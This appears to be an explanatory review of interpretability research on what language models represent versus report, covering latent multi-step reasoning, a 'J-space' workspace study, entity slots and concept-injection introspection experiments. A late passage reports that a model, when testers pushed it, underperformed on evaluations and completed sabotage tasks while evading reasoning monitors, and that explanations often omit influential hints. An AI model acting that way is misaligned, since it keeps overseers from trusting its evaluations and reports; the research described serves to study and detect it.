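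The models did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from several answers. Calderon and colleagues take this to show that models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model given "Oasis" as an option could check where Oasis first played, which needs only the association in its original direction. Nadia can pick "mariposa" from a list in the same way, by translating each Spanish word into English.

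The newest models in this study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, came out in late 2025, so these failures of recall persisted in leading models at the start of 2026. The results don't show whether models released since then have the same problem.

Some questions require two facts in sequence, and a model may retrieve the first too late to use it. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", it has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models often complete the first step in their early layers and the second in later ones. If "Lennon" becomes available only in a late layer, the layers that could have retrieved his wife's name may already have run. The researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones and ran the rest of the model again. In up to two thirds of the failures they examined, at least one such copy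 produced the right answer. They tried many combinations of layers and counted any success, so the result shows that the model could produce these answers with intervention, but not how it could do so on its own.

Writing out the intermediate step can avoid this problem, because "Lennon" then becomes part of the text and goes through all the layers again. Many newer models reason in writing before they answer. However, Biran and colleagues tested older open models, so their results don't show how often newer ones fail when they answer immediately.

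Information can also get lost between two parts of a system. Models that answer questions about images usually pass each image through an encoder, which turns it into vectors for a language model. In 2025, Stephanie Fu and colleagues compared such models' answers with results read directly from their encoders, on tasks such as judging depth or matching points between two pictures. The encoder's output was often good enough to solve a task on which the whole model did little better than chance. Training the language model on these tasks helped more than training the other parts, so the main problem seemed to be that the language model did not use the visual information it received. These systems have changed quickly since then, and today's may use more of what their encoders provide.

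## Which of a language model's representations reach its reports and reasoning?

A probe may rank the right answer first in a model that never gives it, but this doesn't explain why only some of what a model represents reaches its answers. Most probing studies start with a fact and look for it in a model's activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic started instead with the words a model can say. They looked for the internal directions that make the model more likely to say them, then tested whether it also reasons with those directions. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

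### From an activation to a list of words

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to an activation would affect a model's output. Suppose an experimenter shifts the activation at one layer and position slightly in some direction. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later positions that draw on it. The model computes its word scores from these final vectors, so some words become slightly more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

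Which words become more likely depends on the context. Suppose the direction represents spiders. If the model is about to say how many legs a spider has, a nudge along this direction may raise the score for "eight" much more than the score for "spider". Elsewhere it may raise "spider" and do nothing to "eight". These invented numbers show what happens when someone averages over contexts:

| Context | Change in score for "spider" | Change in score for "eight" |
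|---|---|---|
| Question about a spider's legs | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Story about a web | 2.0 | 0 |
| List of garden pests | 2.0 | 0 |
| Film review | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Very little text is about spiders' legs, so the average for "eight" over many contexts would be close to zero. The average therefore shows which words a direction generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than the direction's effect in one particular context.

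Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final,t′ be the final vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative of the second with respect to the first is a matrix called the Jacobian, and its average is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

To read an activation h at that layer, they compute

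lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here W_U is the fixed matrix that the model uses to turn final vectors into word scores, "norm" is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The formula replaces all the remaining layers with their average effect. It gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer and position. On one prompt whose answer was "red", the top token changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" over the course of the layers. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer. On the same prompt, it produced fragments such as "vah" in the earlier layers.

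The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a weighted sum of enough of these directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be produced by a weighted sum of only a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

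A two-number activation shows why the limit on the number of directions matters. Suppose the directions for "rain", "snow" and "hail" are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (5, 1). If two directions are allowed, 4.25 units of "rain" plus 1.25 units of "snow" produce the activation exactly. If only one is allowed, the closest match is 5 units of "rain", so the J-space part is (5, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). The J-space part then has 25 of the 26 units of squared length, or 96 percent of the variance. In Claude, the J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in a layer's activations.

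### The part of a concept that reaches a report

The researchers first asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer", and the model gave that answer. When they swapped the amounts along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the answer changed to "Rugby". This is not very surprising, since the lens finds directions by their effects on words.

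A more informative test compared two parts of each concept's vector. To get the vector, the researchers asked the model to talk about the concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a J-space part, made of 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically held 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They repeated the naming experiment with each part, at equal strength, using new items that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

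| What they swapped | New item reached the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

A trial counted as a success if the new item reached the top five, so the model did not necessarily say it. But swapping the J-space part had a much larger effect than swapping the remainder. Even the remainder's small effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their levels from an unaltered run. Swapping the remainder had apparently worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

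Giving the two parts equal strength made the J-space part much stronger relative to the remainder than it normally is, because the remainder is almost four times as long in the original vector. The experiment therefore shows which part can change a report more easily at equal strength, but not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run. The same difference between the parts appeared when the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model whether it could detect one.

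### Steps that the model doesn't write down

The way the lens is built does not guarantee that a model reasons with these directions. To test whether it does, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate step produced the answer that fitted the new one 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

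Swapping the intermediate step, "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs. If swapping "spider" worked only because its direction contained a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

The researchers then repeated the comparison between the J-space and the rest of the representation, but found a direction for each intermediate step without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that hinted at the same step in different words, and subtracted the average for all the other steps. About 10 to 15 percent of the variance of these directions lay in the J-space. The table gives the results for 90 two-step questions, counting only trials in which the new answer became the most likely one.

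| What they swapped | Answer changed to fit the new step |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The remainder matters more here than it did for naming a sport. But it loses most of its effect when it can't change the J-space, so it seems to contribute to reasoning mainly by changing what the J-space contains. If so, most of a concept's representation has little direct effect on this kind of answer, though it may well matter for something else.

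Some intermediate steps are plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens listed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned rhyme seems to have helped the model choose the words leading up to it.

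Stich thought that beliefs differ from other states because they can combine with almost any other belief. In this study's nearest test of that idea, researchers swapped the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" while it answered different questions about the country. The same swap made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and number words did worst. A single representation can therefore serve several purposes, but the study tested only four for each kind of concept.

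### Writing Spanish without using "Spanish"

If a model needed the J-space for everything, there would be no reason to distinguish access from representation. The clearest evidence that it doesn't comes from passages whose language is obvious but which never name it. The researchers set several tasks about each passage and swapped the name of its language for another throughout the question. With a Spanish passage, the results were as follows:

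| Task | Unaltered | "Spanish" swapped for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was the same across eight passages. The model's answers to direct questions and to questions that required an inference changed to match the swap almost every time, while its continuations and its detection of a foreign sentence mostly stayed the same. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so a word's appearance there doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

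The swap did not change the passage, so the model could have continued in Spanish by attending to the passage's words. It could also have attended to them when asked to name the language, yet it output "French". The two kinds of task must therefore have depended on different internal states, even though the same passage supplied the information for both.

The line-count experiment described earlier goes further, because there the information can be missing from the J-space altogether. Gurnee and colleagues tested eleven passages. When the model just continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right width, but the lens listed no numbers. Swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line breaks because there was nothing to swap. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in one passage, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and at even more when they asked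 only for the first letter of the count. The model correctly answered "F", for a number in the forties, and the swap changed this to "S". The model apparently needed the number in the J-space to work out the letter, even though it never had to state the number.

Claude's count of characters can gain a route to an answer when a question calls for it, unlike the count in the earlier system with three values, which had none. Similarly, when Claude chooses an adjective as the next word of a passage, the lens may not list "adjective", but it does if someone asks Claude beforehand what part of speech is coming. Claude is more flexible in this respect than D.F., because no known question enabled D.F. to report a block's width. A researcher who examines the J-space during one task may therefore miss information that Claude could report during another.

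In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of comments that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe another test, similar to the one in which G.Y. had to say where a pattern had *not* appeared. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was then told to name either the country or a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" direction from the earlier part of the layers where the J-space is active, Claude could still name France when asked to, but when told to name a different country, it named France about five times as often as before. Removing the direction from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. Saying the implied word and deliberately not saying it therefore seem to depend on the J-space at different stages.

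### What a model loses without its J-space

The experiments so far changed one or two concepts at a time, but Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, across a range of layers. They did not remove directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting its answer. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less at most positions.

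They then compared fourteen tasks, including these:

| Effect of removing J-space directions | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even at the heaviest setting | Multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Scores well below those of the smaller, unaltered Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia, analogies, simple ciphers, summaries, translation, writing sonnets |

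On mathematical word problems, removing the directions hurt performance much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This fits the idea that Claude holds intermediate results in the J-space when it doesn't write them down.

The researchers call the tasks that survive automatic and the others flexible. But they suggest defining an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, in which case the label can't explain why a task survives. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space. The table also fits a division between recognising an answer and producing one. A multiple-choice exam and a trivia quiz both test stored facts, but only the quiz requires the model to come up with the answer itself, as Nadia must when she tries to recall "mariposa". This can't be the whole explanation either, because the model can produce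 fluent Spanish without using the J-space's record of the language.

Removing part of the J-space also changed how three Claude models described their own experience when asked. They still wrote fluently, but in a more detached and mechanical way. The same thing happened when they described how someone else felt while waiting for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support descriptions of experience in general, so the effect is not evidence that the models describe themselves accurately.

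### Facts stored in the wrong slot

A model may also be able to use a piece of information for one kind of question but not another. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found an example in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Lindsey also worked on the J-space study, but this study used probes instead of the lens. The model read four-sentence descriptions of eight characters. Each description implied one of fifteen traits, such as patience or bravery. George, for instance, watches raindrops run down windows and carries smooth stones in his pockets.

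Bogdan and Lindsey recorded the activation at the end of each sentence and trained a probe to read from it the trait of every character described so far. They suspected that the model might store a trait differently once the text had moved on to someone else. So they gave the probe four linear classifiers and let it learn how much to rely on each one:

score for a trait = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ + α₄z₄.

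Here z₁ is the first classifier's score, and so on, and the weights α add up to 1. For each character, the probe learned a separate rule that set these weights from the activation. Without being told what to specialise in, one classifier learned to read the trait of the character being described, and another learned to read the trait of the previous character. The two classifiers' learned weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11). So while the model reads about Mark, it carries both Mark's trait and George's, in different forms. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot.

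The model uses the prior-entity slot to compare neighbouring entities, for example to work out who came after Alice in a list or whether two characters in a row have opposite traits. To answer a direct question, such as whether anybody in the story is tall or what the tall person is called, it goes back to the words that described the person and reads the current-entity slot there. It doesn't seem to use the prior-entity slot for these questions, even though a linear probe can read the answer from that slot too.

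This usually does no harm, because the model can always attend to earlier words. It becomes a problem when a sentence requires the model to store two facts at the same word. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the example "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." and asked what Bob prepares. The word "food" completes both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes, so a model has to attach both facts to that word or to the full stop after it. The same is true of "drinks", which is the right answer. The open-weight models did little better than guessing, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 also did poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle such sentences, so the limit doesn't apply to every transformer, though the study doesn't establish how the newer models overcome it.

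Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with their own results because, in both studies, a model can hold the same information in one form that it reports from and another that it doesn't. The parallel is useful because Bogdan and Lindsey did not select their slots by their effects on the model's words.

### What the lens guarantees, and what it can miss

The lens selects directions for their effect on what a model says, so they are bound to have some connection with its reports. This selection doesn't guarantee a connection with silent reasoning, or explain why a swap changes the language the model states but not the language it writes in. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote another of the invited commentaries, suggests why directions for speech might also serve reasoning. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts about him, including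 basketball, before it can know which ones it will need. Many later steps might use "basketball", including the step of saying it. If all these steps read the same direction, a method that looks for the word will also find the concept that the model reasons with.

Gurnee and colleagues found that later parts of the network respond more strongly to lens directions than to most others. They take this as evidence that the J-space broadcasts its contents widely, as the global workspace is supposed to do in people. In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues argue that directions that affect many future words probably have large effects inside the network anyway, and that each might have them through a different mechanism. They accept that some representations in these models are available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single stream, with shared mechanisms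 that control what enters it and where it goes.

There is some evidence of shared mechanisms. The researchers identified the 1 percent of attention heads, in the layers where the J-space is active, that best copy its contents from one position to another. Switching off these heads removed a third of the top 25 words from the lens in the worst-affected layers, while switching off randomly chosen heads removed 14 percent. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5 percent of positions, so the damage was mostly to the J-space. Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive, because the scores used to select the heads are averages, and a head with a high average might copy only part of what the J-space contains.

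The lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has a direction for each token, but many concepts have no single token. "Prompt injection", for example, can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that they belong together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model has related them. Butlin and colleagues point out that the limited vocabulary affects measurements of capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any one time, but the model could have been holding other things that the lens has no direction for.

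The Qwen models, developed in China, have single tokens for whole phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). Nanda's group found that in Qwen 3.6 27B, these tokens appeared in the lens after puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the group steered the model away from them, it recognised puns less often. For example, it took "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as praise for eggs. Nanda calls the result preliminary, and steering may have harmed the model more generally. But if the result is right, a model with a mostly English vocabulary might have a similar state that the lens could not show, because no single token expresses it.

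The lens also finds almost nothing meaningful in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Either those layers contain nothing the model could report, or the average effect over so many later layers is too crude to detect what is there. An experiment that didn't depend on the lens gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", varying the proportions gradually. In the early layers, the activation also changed gradually. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So something in the model changes at about the depth where the lens begins to work, though earlier layers could still contain reportable information.

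Dehaene and Naccache had wanted to see evidence of such a switch because it resembles the ignition that their theory describes in people. They regard the J-space as a close functional parallel to the human workspace, but they stress differences, such as the fact that a transformer has no self-sustaining loops when it processes a token. They have a stake in their theory, but the experiments would be equally good evidence of what a model can report even if the comparison with the brain were wrong.

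### On a model from another company

The J-space results come from Claude models, studied by the company that makes them. Nanda and two colleagues tried to replicate some of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B. They built their lens from 25 passages instead of a thousand, but Gurnee and colleagues' own tests suggest that 25 is enough.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item before the model names it | Weak but positive effect |
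| Holding a concept in mind while copying unrelated text | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in a question in another language | Replicated, including the swaps |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step |
| Planned rhymes | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic with several steps | Did not replicate |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold up and that a model has something like a working memory for intermediate results. He thinks the failures with rhymes and arithmetic could be due to mistakes by his own group or to Qwen's weaker abilities. He also suspects that his two-step questions were too easy. They included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other.

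Gurnee and colleagues ruled out that alternative explanation in Claude by showing that swapping the step took effect earlier. It has not been ruled out in Qwen, so for two-step reasoning the evidence that the J-space carries the unspoken step still comes mainly from Claude. The multilingual result is better evidence that the finding extends to other models, because there the swaps of intermediate concepts did work on Qwen. Nanda's commentary reports no attempt to repeat the experiments that most directly separate what a model can report from what it merely uses: the Spanish and French swap, the line count and the comparison of tasks after ablation.

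## Can a language model report its own internal states?

When a model answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, some internal state produces the answer, but the answer describes France, not the model's internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model must use its own representation of a film review's tone to label the review "negative", yet nobody takes the label as evidence that the model is inspecting that representation.

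A sentence such as "I am thinking of Paris" describes an internal state, but a model could produce it by imitation, so researchers need a way to tell when such a report is genuine.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. Among other things, the description must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate but fails the causal criterion, because it learned to say so in training and did not examine its own architecture. The state must also influence the description internally, and not through text the model has already written. A model that someone has tricked into breaking its rules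 may realise this by reading its own strange replies, but this doesn't count as introspection because any other reader could draw the same conclusion from them.

Finally, the model has to recognise some fact about the state before or while describing it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about", as most answers to that question would, and the stimulation would then make it say "love". The sentence is accurate and depends on the stimulated state by an internal route, but the model recognised nothing about its state before producing the word. Lindsey doesn't claim to have found this kind of recognition inside a model. He looks for indirect evidence by asking questions that the model can't answer just by saying the stimulated word, such as whether it notices an unexpected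 thought.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment, first published in October 2025, puts a known state into a model. He first obtains a vector for a concept such as "bread", using the same kind of subtraction that the J-space study later used. He tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, he adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question through the end of the reply. He adds nothing on control trials.

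Another model grades the replies. A reply counts as a success if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought and then names the right concept. The claim has to come first so that the tested model can't have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials.

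The model detected injections best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. At later layers, it sometimes detected the injection only after writing the injected word. In one reply it denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. Weak injections usually had no effect on its answer. Strong ones could make it write about the concept instead of answering, and very strong ones produced garbled text. It was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

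Lindsey also checked whether the injections just made the model more likely to say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. But he could verify only whether the model detected an injection and named the right concept. When the model added that a thought felt "overly intense", it may have been making that up.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the other models, more capable ones did not reliably do better. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes claimed to detect thoughts on control trials. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, could not tell the two kinds of trial apart.

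In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations that came before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. This meets the requirement of causal dependence, but it also shows that an outsider can make the model report an intention it never had.

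### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Other researchers have since repeated the injection experiment on models that anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, focused on the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The table shows how often these models claimed to detect a thought, whether or not they named the right one.

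| Model | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 54% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 32% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained as an assistant | 39% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | 40–42% | 42% |

Both versions of Gemma answered yes to about 40 percent of the injections, but the base model answered yes just as often when nothing had been injected, so its answers didn't indicate whether there had been an injection. Macar and colleagues traced the ability in a model whose developers publish every stage of its training. It was still absent after the model was trained to imitate good replies, and appeared when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse replies.

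The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen was right at most 14 percent of the time at any layer, and 75 percent of its wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things rather than things related to the injected concept. If the models had partial access to what the vector meant, we would expect related guesses, such as another instrument when "trumpets" was injected.

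Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply. The model still claimed to detect a thought about as often as before, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Much of its success at naming the concept therefore seems to come from ordinary steering, which makes a model more likely to talk about a concept whether or not it has noticed anything. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people detect something real and then invent an explanation for it.

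Some evidence suggests that models can identify more of the content. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the first part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed the injection, and asked the model which of nine concepts had been injected. With the most favourable prompt, the model's scores for the nine options at a late layer carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the correct answer. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this test doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it.

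Even a model's claim to have detected an injected thought can be misleading, because the injection may also make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that strong injections in Llama 3.1 8B raised the score for "yes" by 3.19 when the model was asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when it was asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The larger models have a milder form of this problem. At one setting where Qwen3-235B detected injections well, it also claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, though it said yes more often to the question about injected thoughts.

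A tendency to say yes can't help a model locate an injection, so Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The same small Llama model was right up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, but only when they injected the concept in an early layer.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigated how three other small models do something similar. The models had to name which of ten positions had been altered or answer "none". A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported any change, while one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers made these later heads attend to an unaltered position, the models named that position more often than any other. The reports therefore depend on a particular internal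 route, which meets the requirement of causal dependence.

Locating a change may still require fairly little ability. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, using the activation at the end of the prompt. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. An injection leaves a trace that spreads to later positions by itself, so a model that can read this trace may have no access to the rest of its processing.

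Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect injections specifically. When a prompt told Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen3-32B that it was obsessed with some concept, the model often reported an injected thought, although nothing had been injected. Even when the researchers added the option of saying that someone had manipulated the prompt, the models could not tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. They may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues also note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became unusually long. Its reports would often be correct, even though the rule would not represent anything about the system's states.

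Zou and colleagues think that noticing an anomaly can itself be introspection, provided the anomaly is internal, causes the report, and isn't merely translated into words. This dispute is partly about what should count as introspection. But a model can report an anomaly with little ability to identify what the altered state represents, and that matters more than the definition for finding out what the model believes.

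### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Nobody injects vectors into a model in ordinary use, so some researchers test how well models describe their normal behaviour. A model could do this accurately by using general knowledge of how such models behave, as an observer would. People also seem to have what philosophers call privileged access to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can usually notice without watching what they do. A model with privileged access should describe itself better than an outsider with the same evidence can.

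In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But Singh and colleagues note that it might have done so by simulating itself. For example, a model asked whether its answer to a sum would be even can work out the sum and check. Simulating itself gives a model an advantage over other models, but doesn't require it to represent anything about its own states.

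Song and colleagues used questions about grammar to test whether models have an advantage in reporting on themselves. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and two colleagues tested whether models could report their temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature had been high or low. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, other models judged this just as well from the prompt and the sentence alone. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, models generally claimed a high temperature whatever the setting, so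 they seem to have judged by the style of the text.

The results from 2026 are also mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's responses to altered prompts. Training made these predictions much more accurate, but neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models could predict a model's behaviour more accurately from its own explanation of an answer than from the explanation of an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Some of this advantage could come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out any reasoning before they answer.

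These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first study tested small models after training and the second tested what untrained explanations add. An explanation may also be informative because the model that wrote it shares the habits of the model it describes, even if the explanation isn't based on what happened in this case. A similar difficulty applies to a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, which trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different considerations when making decisions. The models could then report those weights accurately, and no observer could have guessed them from the question. But the models may have stored facts about themselves during training and reported them without monitoring their decisions.

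### Explaining how it got the answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5, and combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model's answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Its training data presumably contained many descriptions of that method. The model's explanation was plausible but wrong, like those of the shoppers who praised the softness of identical stockings.

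Written reasoning doesn't fully solve this problem. A written step can be a real part of the computation, but the text may still omit other things that influenced the answer. A model that writes out the school method may really use it, yet not mention that something in the prompt had already suggested 95.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and a complete explanation would mention that. In the experiments that *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews, models that used a hint acknowledged it in only a minority of cases. The omission alone doesn't show why a model left the hint out. The model may have had no access to the hint's influence, or it may have learned in training that a good solution doesn't cite a leaked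 answer.

Companies also monitor written reasoning for signs that a model is misbehaving, so omissions can let misbehavior go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

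Most of this evidence comes from tests in which testers told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can leave out more than how it usually behaves. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, a record of reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is now weaker evidence that the model wasn't doing anything else.

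Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Astra, a looped transformer, passes activations through the same layers more than once, so it can do more computation before it writes each token. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

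### When a model reports nothing

Suppose a model detects 20 percent of injections and never raises a false alarm, and half of all trials contain an injection. A "yes" then settles the question. A "no" is much less informative, because the probability that there was an injection is still

0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = 44 percent,

compared with 50 percent before the model answered. The model may have no access to the injected state, or it may have access but no training or encouragement to report it.

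Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model given a plain prompt almost always denied that an injection had occurred. The probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When they added a document explaining how a transformer could retrieve information about its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9 percent after an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. When they read the model's layers with the logit lens, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply, so the last layers were apparently suppressing the answer. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate, which suggests that a prompt that improves one model's reports may not help another model and may even make its reports worse.

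Training models to refuse requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, Gemma's detection rate for injections rose from 11 to 64 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 percent. They also trained a single vector to add to the network's activations. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. Which layers worked best changed little, so they think the vector mainly strengthened an ability the model already had.

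In other cases, a model may contain the information but be unable to use it in its answers. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, Rubin and colleagues' probe could find the altered sentence 98 percent of the time, but the model's own answers were no better than guesses. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 90 percent of the time. It may have learned to use the trace of the change in its answers, or it may only have learned to understand the question. Even then, its accuracy was only 38 percent when the researchers injected the change six layers later, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that a model can't report such changes at all.

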